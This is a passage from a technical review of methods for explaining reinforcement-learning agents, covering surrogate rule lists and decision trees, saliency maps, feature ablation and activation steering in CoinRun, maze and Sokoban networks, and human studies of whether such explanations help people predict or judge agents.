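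Fidelity was above 95% in CartPole and Acrobot with eight bands, but only about 78% in LunarLander with twelve. A useful baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the agent's most common action. The frequency of that action is not reported, but it can be estimated for CartPole. CartPole's two actions push the cart equally hard in opposite directions, and a cart pushed one way much more often than the other would soon run off the track. The baseline should therefore be about 50%, which means that 95% fidelity achieves about 90% of the possible improvement. LunarLander has four actions, so its baseline is at least 25% and could be far higher.

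As the number of bands rose from two to twelve, the lists grew from 9 rules to about 120 in CartPole, and from 20 to about 300 in LunarLander. The extra rules didn't always raise the return much. In CartPole, a list of about 34 rules had an average return of 473, compared with 480 for the longest lists and 490 for the agent.

Garrido-Merchán also proves why precise copies can become so large. Suppose an agent pushes right whenever its position plus its speed is above zero. On a graph of position against speed, the boundary between its two actions is a diagonal line. Rules that test one feature at a time can only approximate that line with a staircase. Doubling the number of bands into which each feature is divided, B, halves the remaining disagreement. But with d features, the number of cells that the boundary crosses grows in proportion to B^(d−1), so doubling B multiplies it by 8 for four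 features and by 128 for eight. One rule can cover many cells, and the actual rule lists grew much more slowly than this, but on LunarLander they still fell well short of closely matching the agent.

Rules can be much shorter when they use the right features. In DoorKey, another task with a key, a door and a goal, Garrido-Merchán fitted decision trees to the same agents using two sets of features. Trees that tested coordinates, such as whether the agent was in column 5 or beyond, had a median of 359 leaves with one fitting method and 387 with the other. Their returns were 0.61 and 0.51, respectively, compared with the agent's 0.97. Trees that tested relations, such as whether the agent was facing the key, had 17 and 14 leaves, matched the agent's return and agreed with it in about 98.7% of states. A Prolog list with a median of nine rules agreed with the agent in 90.7% of states.

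The nine rules are easy to read partly because another program does the difficult computation. A rule such as "if there is a path to the goal, take the next step along it" calls a search routine that finds the shortest path. The agent is a neural network and may not search for paths at all, so the rule describes where the agent goes but not how the network chooses the route.

### Copying the agent or performing well

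Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, describes a dilemma behind many of these results. A simple surrogate usually can't copy everything the agent does, so its designer has to decide which errors to accept. A surrogate trained for fidelity keeps the agent's mistakes and may add dangerous new ones, while one trained for return corrects the agent's mistakes and so no longer describes the agent. A method that produces a good readable controller may therefore fail to explain an existing agent, and vice versa.

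Garrido-Merchán fitted rule lists to KeyDoor agents whose training had stopped early, then had a program add, remove and reorder rules, keeping only changes that raised the return. After at most two changes, the lists reached the best possible return in 14 of 15 runs, but their average disagreement with the agent's preferred actions rose from 29.2% to 31.5%. Garrido-Merchán therefore calls the result a repaired program and not a faithful clone.

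Simple rules fitted to an agent's actions can perform better than the agent, even when they are meant only to imitate it. For the fully trained agents, the six-rule lists already earned the best possible return, more than the agents themselves, so the program could not improve them. An agent's mistakes are often scattered exceptions to a sensible pattern, and a short list has room only for the pattern. The list is therefore a good controller, but it hides the mistakes from someone looking for the agent's faults.

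*Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) responds to the dilemma by training the surrogate on a measure of fidelity as well as the reward. It reports better performance and better consistency with the agent than earlier methods in the strategy game StarCraft II. Both can improve at once if the earlier surrogates were poor. But once a surrogate is as good as its size allows, someone still has to decide how much weight to give to matching the agent.

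Across the robot's 100 junctions, the charging-point rule makes 5 mistakes and lowers return by 120, while the staircase rule makes 15 mistakes and lowers return by 15. If each mistake carries an additional penalty of λ, the total losses are 120 + 5λ and 15 + 15λ. The staircase rule has the lower total when λ is below 10.5, and the charging-point rule does when λ is above 10.5. The right λ depends on what the surrogate is for, so it can't be determined from the agent or its training data.

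### Unfamiliar situations

Most fidelity figures come from states much like the ones used to fit the surrogate. The test of the Atari trees used extra idle moves, but these were only a mild change.

Garrido-Merchán made a larger change in DoorKey, fitting every surrogate on 8×8 grids and testing it on 6×6 and 16×16 grids. The trees that used coordinates scored zero on both new sizes because "column 5" no longer meant the same place. The Prolog lists scored 0.947 on the 6×6 grids and 0.988 on the 16×16 grids, close to the agents' 0.950 and 0.978. The trees that used relations did about as well.

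This is good evidence that rules about relations carry over to new layouts better than rules about coordinates. It is weaker evidence that the relational rules still describe the agent in those layouts, because the comparison is between returns. The path-finding routine works on a grid of any size, so the Prolog list would probably have solved the large grids even if the agent had failed to.

In CoinRun's training levels, the rules "move right" and "go to the coin" would both match the agent well and earn a high return. In new levels where the coin has been moved, "go to the coin" would earn more than the agent but predict its actions badly, while "move right" would still match the agent as it runs past the coin. Return would therefore favour the wrong rule in the new levels, and only a comparison with the agent's actual moves would identify the right one.

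## What does direct inspection of the policy show that the outputs do not?

Comparing moves can show that "move right" describes the CoinRun agent better than "go to the coin", but not what inside the network makes it move right. To find out, researchers inspect the network directly. They change parts of its input, read its activations (the numbers its units compute between the screen and the action probabilities), or edit the activations and weights, and watch what the agent does.

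### Saliency maps for the actor and the critic

A saliency map is a heat map of the input that highlights the regions with the most effect on an output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made separate maps for the actor and the critic of several Atari agents. Their program blurs a small patch of the current frame, runs the network on the original and the blurred frame, and measures how far the outputs differ:

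S_actor = ½ Σₐ (h(a) − h′(a))²

S_critic = ½ (V − V′)²

Here h(a) is the actor's score for action a before the softmax, and h′ and V′ are the outputs for the blurred frame. The program repeats this for patches all over the screen.

The actor and critic shared every layer except the last, yet the regions that most affected their outputs were generally very different. In Breakout, the critic's map highlighted the upper left corner of the brick wall, where the agent digs a tunnel to get the ball behind the bricks. The actor's map highlighted the ball and the paddle. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted the next alien while the critic's map still highlighted one the agent had just shot. The critic's map moved to the new target later, as the reward came closer. The critic's map alone would show where the reward was coming from but leave out much of what influenced the agent's actions.

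The maps also suggested explanations that nobody had reached by watching the games. The Pong agent often won points with a shot its opponent couldn't return, after seeming to lure the opponent out of position. While the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted little except the agent's paddle, and not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that works against a predictable opponent. This is plausible, but the agent also has a memory of earlier frames, so it may not have needed the current one to locate the ball.

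To check the method against a known answer, they trained agents to predict an expert agent's moves and coded the expert's preferred move into a few pixels at the top of each frame. Control agents saw random pixels in the same place. Both groups scored at or above human baselines and looked alike in play, but in all three games the maps clearly distinguished the agents that relied on the coded pixels. The action probabilities would probably not have distinguished them, since both groups had learned to predict the same expert.

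The size of a highlight is harder to interpret, because a patch can be highlighted brightly without affecting the robot's choice. Suppose that blurring a patch raises the robot's scores at the junction from 5 and 4 to 7 and 6. The actor's saliency is then 4, but the robot still goes left with probability 0.73. If blurring another patch makes both scores 4.5, the saliency is only 0.25, but the probability of going left falls to 0.5.

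Other ways of making the maps can produce clearer results for the critic than for the actor. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) used the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to tiny changes in each pixel. For an actor-critic agent in Breakout, the actor's gradients were too faint to see until the researchers multiplied them by 250, while one of the critic's maps clearly highlighted the ball and the agent. The critic's map explains the value estimate, so presenting it as an explanation of the agent's choice of action could mislead people.

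### Testing what a map suggests

In 11 papers, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019, *Exploratory Not Explanatory*) found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with a further experiment to test it.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the game. They moved objects in the game's program, which produces proper frames, whereas blurring or masking pixels produces images that the game could never show. They used one actor-critic method, A2C, and three kinds of saliency map.

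In Breakout, the saliency map highlighted a tunnel in the bricks, but the highlight depended on the tunnel's location and not just its presence. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways to test the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If the network recognised tunnels as such, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it became weaker on one side and stronger on the other, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore it. The test compared maps rather than shots, so it leaves open whether the agent would still have hit the ball towards the moved tunnel.

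In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the score display almost as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze the display, reset it at intervals, filled it with random numbers or made it count down. The agent received less reward in every case, usually because it died early, so the display did affect the agent, as the map indicated. But the highlight on the score stayed much the same whether the agent's reward fell a little or a lot. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

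The third explanation was that the agent watches nearby enemies to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance had no consistent relationship with its saliency, and moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect, even though enemies seemed brighter when they were close.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore an agent's behavior rather than to explain it. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview of the field, likewise treats them as a source of hypotheses to test with other methods. The Amidar result supports this advice, since the map correctly highlighted something odd that mattered but did not show how the agent used it.

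### Blinding a CoinRun agent to one kind of hazard

Another approach is to look for features inside the network and then remove one. Researchers did this with a PPO agent trained on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. The only reward was for collecting the coin, so the value estimate was roughly the probability of finishing the level.

The team first divided the value estimate among the activations of a middle layer. They used integrated gradients, which gives activation aᵢ the share

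aᵢ ∫₀¹ (∂V/∂aᵢ)(αa) dα

The integral averages the effect of aᵢ on V as all the activations grow together from zero to their actual values, and the shares add up to V(a) − V(0). Suppose V is the product of two activations, one for a coin and one for clear ground, and both equal 1. Each gets a share of ½. Multiplying each activation by its gradient at the end point would give each a share of 1, and the shares would then add up to twice V(a) − V(0).

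Each position in each channel of the layer has its own share, but a few shares usually make up most of the total. A channel is a grid of activations that detect the same pattern at different places on the screen. Non-negative matrix factorization then groups channels whose shares tend to occur together. The researchers labelled each group by looking at the frames that activated it most strongly, and found groups for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, among others.

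They could then trace sudden changes in the value estimate to particular objects. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another frame it fell from 94% to 85%, mostly because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

The shares can still mislead when objects occur together. For example, long walls and coins both appear at the end of a level. If V should rise by 2% there, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The forecast is the same either way, but in the second case the wall looks unfavorable.

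To test the labels, the team edited the next layer's weights so that the layer no longer received one of the features. If v is the feature's direction in channel space, multiplying the activations by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² removes only the part along v. Each version of the network then played 10,000 levels. The table shows the share of levels each version failed, by cause.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
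|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Failures from buzzsaws became 34 times as common, while other failures hardly changed. The second edit was less precise, since failures from enemies moving right also rose eightfold, perhaps because enemies can turn around. A map of the agent's input couldn't have supported such a specific prediction.

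The edit also only partly blinded the network to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit produced about 39% of the increase in these failures that invisibility did, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

The team had found these features by studying the value estimate, V, but the failures were in the actor's choice of actions. The actor and the critic shared their last hidden layer, so both could use a buzzsaw detector. Studying V helped because it led to these shared features, but that doesn't mean a low V made the agent jump. In another CoinRun agent, the critic's value estimate peaked at a wall that the agent ran straight through.

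### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

Besides their CoinRun agents, Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agents sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of these networks, which has 3.5 million weights.

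In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some square, three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the number of steps. For an agent that maximised discounted reward, only the number of steps would matter, since it can't walk through walls. This agent's choice therefore seems to depend partly on whether the cheese looks close.

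A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. Mini and colleagues found 11 whose activations marked the position of the cheese. To test these, they replaced the 11 channels' activations in one maze with those from another. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should change the action only when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the deciding square changed 40% of the time when the positions differed and 11% when they were the same. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some other information.

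The researchers then removed the cheese from the maze and set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze as if cheese were there. They scored this by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the direct route to the target. On 13-by-13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited the single activation and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

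These scores are not success rates. If every step has a probability of 0.647, the agent has only about a 1% chance of walking a ten-step route without a wrong move, although it may still arrive by correcting its mistakes. The unedited network already favours squares near the route to the top right-hand corner, and those were the easiest targets. Moving the actual cheese redirected the agent better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of finding cheese that the researchers missed.

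Mini and colleagues also subtracted the whole difference that the cheese makes to the layer's activations. This made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the difference a second time had no effect. For a similar edit based on the corner, only adding worked. These edits can therefore change the agent's goals to some extent, but they can't both strengthen and weaken each goal.

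### Rewriting a Sokoban agent's plan

A maze agent's goal is a place, but a Sokoban agent also has to work out a sequence of pushes. Bush and colleagues use probes to decode such plans from the agent's activations. They call this planning if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by their consequences, and acts on them.

The evidence for the second condition is mostly examples. In some levels, the decoded plan first moves a box along an obvious but blocked route, then changes to a longer one that works. Plans also improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network time to compute while the board stayed the same.

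For the third condition, they built levels with a short and a long route. There were 25 designs for the agent's own route and 25 for a box, each in eight rotated or mirrored versions, which gave 200 levels of each type. A probe has a direction w for each answer it can give, such as "the agent will step here from the left" or "never". The researchers added the direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the direction for the right move at the start of the long one:

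g′(x,y) = g(x,y) + w

An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Edits to the last of the three layers almost always redirected the agent. Edits to the first and second layers redirected the agent in 94.6% and 90.1% of attempts, respectively, and a box in 56.2% and 72.7%. Edits using random directions of similar size worked in about 30% to 34% of attempts. Some random directions worked far better than others, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can make an agent avoid it. The 56.2% for boxes in the first layer is therefore much less convincing than the other results.

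Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another network with the same design. The plan decoded from it predicted actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent also paced in circles at the start of some levels, which gave the network more time to compute. The action probabilities show only that the agent chose moves that made no progress in the level, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The decoded plan got longer and better over the first few steps, which provides a reason for the pacing.

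A later study of that network by Taufeeque and colleagues shows how the weights build the plan. Some weights mark a first move next to each box and each target. Others extend these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two routes remain, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other. Because long routes fade before they are complete, the researchers predicted that strengthening the weights that extend them would help on bigger boards. Multiplying those weights by 1.4 enabled an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level.

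The same study found something in the network that behaves a little like a Q-function. Activations for a move are positive if the move leads towards a target and negative if it leads into an obstacle, and they help to decide between routes. But they don't fall with the length of the route, as Q-values would when every step carries a penalty of 0.1. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the activations marking it meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues were able to use this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

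These findings suggest that the critic probably gets its value estimate, V, by counting how many squares the plan covers. If so, the agent forms the plan first, and the critic computes V from it. A rise in V as the boxes approached their targets would still be a good forecast of the reward, but the agent would not have chosen its route by comparing such forecasts.

### Looking for a value estimate inside the policy

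An actor might still compute its own value estimate, separate from the critic's. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for one in PPO agents that play Pong against each other, mainly in an agent whose actor and critic are separate networks.

The researchers trained a probe without examples of correct values. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the values of the same position from the two players' viewpoints should add up to zero. They trained the probe's outputs to meet this condition and added a term to the training objective to stop it from answering zero every time.

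The probe found a direction that behaved like value in the critic's late layers. In the actor, it found features that track which side the ball was on and which side it was moving towards. Like value, these features reverse when the viewpoint changes, so they meet the probe's condition equally well. Probes trained on the critic's outputs did find value information in the actor, but Dumas and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of any of the probes. The critic was also a poor guide, because its estimates stayed roughly even until the ball had passed a player.

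Even a very accurate probe would not show that the actor uses a value. An actor has to represent the ball's position and direction to play at all, and a probe could combine these into a good forecast of who will win the point even if the network never makes that forecast itself. To show that the actor uses a value, researchers would have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the paddle moves as predicted.

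Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes of a Sokoban agent gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. In tests on 10,000 moves, editing along the probe directions for the agent's own movement changed the move as intended 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for editing the plan channels. For box movements the difference was much smaller, 82.5% against 86.3%.

### Judging fidelity by intervention

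The CoinRun, maze and Sokoban studies judge an explanation by how often changes that should alter the agent's behaviour actually do. Researchers usually judge surrogates instead by how often they choose the same action as the agent.

In the example of the robot's 100 junctions, the surrogate rule "right if there is a charging point on the right, otherwise left" matches 95 of the robot's choices. If every corridor with a charging point also has a yellow sign, a rule about yellow signs matches the same 95, so the match doesn't establish what causes the choices. Now suppose we find an activation that seems to represent a charging point on the right. When we switch it off at the 15 junctions that have one, the robot turns left at 14 of them. A random change of the same size makes it turn left at only one. This is good evidence that the activation causes the right turns at these junctions. To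 rule out the sign, we would still have to show the robot a sign without a charging point and see whether the activation responds. The test also covers only 15 of the 100 junctions, and the network may use something else entirely at the five with a staircase.

An intervention's score should be compared with the highest score it could be expected to reach, as well as with a baseline. In the maze, replacing the cheese channels changed the move 40% of the time. The best comparison is how often the move changes when someone moves the real cheese. That rate would also be below 100%, because two positions of the cheese often lie in the same direction from the deciding square, and moving the cheese between them would not change the move.

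The result of an edit also depends on how sure the agent is. At the junction, left leads right by 1 in the scores that go into the softmax, so an edit that lowers the lead by 2 would reverse the robot's preference. An action with a probability of 99.99% leads a single alternative by 9.2, and the same reduction would leave its probability above 99.9%. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) saw this in VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft. Removing the output of one of its attention heads, the units that select information from earlier frames, changed its actions only when it was uncertain. Measuring the change in the scores would reveal effects that don't show up in the actions.

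Adding a high activation to the maze network was enough to attract the agent, but this doesn't show that the agent normally depends on that activation. Removing the buzzsaw feature showed that the CoinRun agent did depend on it. But removing a feature the agent uses can have little effect if the network has another way of getting the same information. Large edits are also a problem because they can produce activations that never occur in normal play. Copying activations from another maze is less likely to do this than setting one by hand.

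Interventions can also test simplified models of an agent's behaviour. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) adds random disturbances to an agent's actions and records the effect on its total reward. It then fits a simple causal model that has to respond to such disturbances much as the original system does. In simulated tasks, including robot table tennis, this method revealed biases in the policies and ways they fail. Unlike edits to one channel, it covers whole episodes. It explains why a policy succeeds or fails, but not how the network computes its actions.

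### What inspection costs

Researchers do much of this work by eye. Taufeeque and colleagues manually inspected all 96 channels of the Sokoban network and could find no clear meaning for 21 of them. They later used a simple automatic labelling method on four more networks, and the results supported the same account. Their description is one of the most complete of any trained agent, but it covers a small network that plays one game.

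Inspection also requires the network to contain features that people can recognise. In the CoinRun study, two researchers judged what share of features made sense in agents trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels. Their ratings ranged from 4% to 53% with 100 levels and from 70% to 96% with 100,000. The agents trained on few levels had largely memorised them, and their features often responded to irrelevant background objects. The exact figures are unreliable because the judges could partly guess which agent they were looking at, but inspection seems to be hardest for agents that have learned the wrong things.

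Larger agents are even harder to inspect. VPT has 250 million weights, about 70 times as many as the maze network. Its actions are random enough that identical situations lead to different episodes, and Jucys and colleagues needed over 500 attempts to reproduce one behaviour they had seen on their first try. They did find a serious error by guessing that the agent might rely on superficial features and arranging a scene to test this, without having identified the mechanism inside the network. When a villager in brown clothes stood still under green leaves, VPT attacked him as if he were a tree, and it killed him in roughly 30% of episodes. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports that relatively little work has been done on interpreting neural networks for robots.

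### When the policy is a small tree

Most of these problems disappear if the agent itself is a small decision tree. Suppose a designer replaces the robot's network with the rule "right if there is a staircase on the left, otherwise left". The rule is now the policy, so its fidelity is 100% by definition. Nobody has to search for a staircase feature or test whether the robot uses it. One can find out what would have changed a decision by changing the answer to the staircase question and following the other branch, in unfamiliar buildings as well as familiar ones.

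If a tree only imitates a network, as VIPER's Pong tree does, an error in the tree may not exist in the network. But if the tree chooses the agent's actions, the error is the agent's own, and correcting the tree fixes it.

A tree with hundreds of leaves is still too large to understand as a whole, and if a separate network recognises the staircase from a camera image, that network needs inspecting too.

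## Do these explanations help people predict, judge or repair an agent?

How large a tree people can understand depends on who they are and what they need it for. Researchers have therefore tested explanations by asking volunteers to predict an agent's next action, pick the better of two agents, or identify an agent's goal. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help much with another.

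### Predicting the next action

For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack an object in one of four quadrants. For each quadrant, it had a separate Q-value for each of six kinds of reward, such as damage to enemy forts, and it attacked the quadrant with the highest total.

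Participants predicted the attack, then saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw reward decomposition, drawn as a bar for each kind of reward. A third saw saliency maps of the objects that most affected each bar, and a fourth saw both. Because the explanation came after the prediction, participants had to apply what they had learned to the next situation.

No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. At four decision points, at least 75% of the people who saw no explanations were still right. At three others, the group that saw both explanations did worst and the group that saw neither did best. Some people who saw both tried to account for everything they had seen, while one person who saw neither correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. The group that saw both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with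 10 for the other three groups combined.

The hardest cases were two decisions in which the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. No group beat the 25% expected from guessing. For one of these decisions, everyone who had seen only the reward bars was wrong, apparently because the bars didn't show how much the agent's own health mattered.

The explanations did help participants describe the agent. At the end of the session, participants explained in their own words how it made decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. Those who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Participants who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored higher than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

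Part of this gain may come from how the researchers introduced the bars. They had described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and a quarter of the basic marks went to people who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the 46 people who made this point, 36 had seen the bars and may have learned it from the description rather than from studying the agent.

The evidence that saliency maps have a special strength is weak. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps. If half of all participants saw the maps and the maps made no difference, at least 10 of those 15 would have seen them about 15% of the time.

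Other studies have also found no clear evidence that saliency maps help people predict an agent's actions. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pacman agent's moves no better with maps that highlighted whole objects than with plain screenshots. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, review two earlier experiments with reinforcement-learning agents, one by Anderson and colleagues, that found no clear advantage for saliency maps in predicting actions. Maps did help people predict the outputs of image classifiers, but people using them were still right only about 60% of the time.

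Examples of an agent's behaviour can work better. In two studies that Huber and colleagues review, people predicted an agent's actions better after seeing examples chosen to suit how people generalise. But people generalise differently in different contexts, so no single way of choosing examples will always be best.

A more recent success is *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2025). It trains extra models alongside the policy to learn how each source of reward affects the agent in different states, then uses them to explain why the agent took one action rather than another. In two studies, people who read these explanations predicted the agent's actions better than people who read standard explanations. The extra models don't choose the actions, so this shows that an account of where rewards come from can help people predict an agent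 even if the policy doesn't use it.

### Choosing the better agent

Someone choosing between two robots needs to know which is more competent, and may not care about any particular decision. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) tested whether a short summary of an agent's important moments helps people make that choice. Participants watched summaries of Pacman agents of differing skill and chose one to play on their behalf. Each summary contained five 40-step clips from 50 simulated games.

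People were significantly more likely to choose the better agent after watching HIGHLIGHTS summaries than after watching randomly chosen clips or the first clips of the agent's play, which is roughly what a person would see by watching until they ran out of time. They also rated the HIGHLIGHTS summaries as more helpful. A variant that avoids similar scenes improved their choices further.

Huber and colleagues later applied this variant to agents that used deep networks, whereas the original agents had computed their Q-values from seven features. They compared the important scenes it selected with random clips, each with and without saliency maps, and asked people to choose the better of two Pacman agents and to describe an agent's strategy. The important scenes helped significantly with both tasks. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, although it helped people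 identify some of the information the agents relied on.

In these experiments, the choice of scenes mattered more than an explanation of each one. The Q-values were used only to select the clips, and people judged the agents by watching them act. However, each agent gets its own summary, so the clips may show two agents in quite different situations. Seeing two robots at the same junctions, especially those where they turn different ways, would be more useful for comparing them.

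*xSRL* (2024) asked people questions about two sets of agents, safe and unsafe, in a navigation task. Local explanations covered single states where the agent estimated a high risk, and global explanations covered the whole policy. People with only local explanations answered 48.14% of questions correctly for one set of agents and 68.88% for the other. People with only global explanations scored 60.37% and 73.7%. This suggests that seeing an agent's overall behaviour helps people judge it more than seeing details about a few risky moments.

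### Working out what an agent wants

Reward decomposition is most useful for identifying an agent's priorities. Septon and colleagues tested it with 127 people using a simulated highway and 159 using Pacman. They trained agents with different rewards. One highway agent, for example, received 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants decided which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent.

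Each participant saw scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars. The bars significantly improved answers in both environments, whichever scenes people saw. HIGHLIGHTS scenes helped significantly only in Pacman, and only without bars. Combining bars with HIGHLIGHTS scenes was not significantly better overall than combining them with random scenes, but it seemed to help when an agent's priorities were close. The table shows the share of correct answers for two such agents.

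| What participants saw | Highway agent that put speed before lane changes | Pacman agent that put ghosts before normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Random scenes and reward bars | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes and reward bars | 0.55 | 0.31 |

All four groups did worse on the Pacman agent than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time with three possible answers. Normal pills fill the maze, so even an agent whose main goal is to eat ghosts spends much of its time eating pills. People may have mistaken the most frequent behaviour for the most important goal. HIGHLIGHTS scenes reduced this error but did not remove it.

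Three features of the design favour the bars or limit what the result means. The researchers decided what each Pacman agent really preferred by looking at its Q-values and actions over several full games, so people who saw the bars had some of the evidence used to set the right answers. The groups with bars also saw still images, while the others watched videos. Finally, the agents used HRA, the method whose components had large errors in the tests by Juozapaitis and colleagues. The study tested whether people can read priorities from the bars, but didn't check that the bars predict the rewards correctly.

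Within these limits, this is good evidence that Q-values can help people understand an agent that uses them to choose its actions. The participants correctly learned that the agent picks the action with the highest predicted score. Someone who learned the same about a PPO agent would be misinformed, and clear bars might make the mistake more convincing.

### Reading a surrogate

Two human studies tested decision trees fitted to a PPO agent that plays MsPacman. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and *ReShap* had 50 participants. In both studies, participants used the tree to work out which action it would give for the game states they saw. The researchers recorded their answers, response times and, after four trials, their trust in the tree on a scale from 1 to 5.

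One question in *ReShap* gives Feature 2 as 6,187.522, Feature 4 as 765.015 and Feature 12 as 6,892.513. Qian and Zhao's tree tests whether Feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then whether Feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, and then whether Feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. All three are true, so the reader can arrive at the correct answer, action 7, without knowing anything about Pacman.

Both studies counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree, even if the agent would have done something else. They therefore tested whether people can follow the tree, but not whether they understand the agent. Someone who read Qian and Zhao's RoadRunner tree for the DQN perfectly would score 100% in such a study, but would correctly predict the agent's action only 54.7% of the time.

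The features are also unlabelled, so a reader can't tell whether Feature 12 relates to a ghost, a pill or the walls. The reader can use the tree to predict what the agent will do when a ghost appears only if someone first converts the new screen into the same 16 numbers.

The questions in *ReShap* also seem not to match its tree. The tree printed for this agent first tests whether Feature 13 is at most 0.81, but none of the four questions gives a value for Feature 13. The features and the size of the numbers in the questions fit Qian and Zhao's earlier tree instead. If participants used that tree, their answers are not evidence about the new method's trees.

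Neither study had a comparison group that worked without the tree or with a different surrogate. Qian and Zhao conclude that their method enhances trust, but they would need such a group to show that trust rose. A better test would ask people to study the tree, then predict the agent's moves in new game scenes without it, and would compare their scores with those of people who had only watched the agent play.

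### Measuring readability without people

Because human studies are expensive, some researchers measure the surrogate instead. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) convert policies into simple programs, then measure each program's size and how long it takes to choose an action. These measurements are meant to approximate the effort a person would need to work out the action by hand. They report that the results lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies.

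Such measurements are useful for comparing surrogates with the same inputs. In the worked example in *ReShap*, a reader makes three comparisons to follow the printed MsPacman tree for the PPO agent. The linear regression for the same agent has twelve terms, so a reader may need twelve multiplications for each move.

But a program's size doesn't depend on whether its features mean anything to people. "If F13 is above 0.81, take action 7" is about as short as "if there is a charging point on the right, go right". Size does depend on what counts as part of the program. Garrido-Merchán's nine-rule surrogate is much longer if the path-finding code behind the rules is included, although a person may find "take the next step along the path" clear. Like the tree-reading studies, these measurements don't show whether a simple surrogate is wrong about the agent.

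### Finding and repairing faults

To repair an agent, a person has to notice a fault, find where it occurs, and change the agent without causing new problems. Studies with people have mostly tested the first two steps. Huber and colleagues mention an experiment in which summaries of interesting moments helped people identify situations where an agent needed more training.

In the strategy game of Anderson and colleagues, the reward bars showed a fault that could not be seen in the agent's play. The agent expected many of its attacks on an enemy to be followed by large penalties for attacking its own side. It had learned its Q-values while still making random moves, which sometimes hit friendly units. The estimates still included those penalties after the random moves had stopped. All eight participants who noticed the fault had seen the bars. If half of the participants saw the bars and the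 bars made no difference, the probability of this would be 1 in 256.

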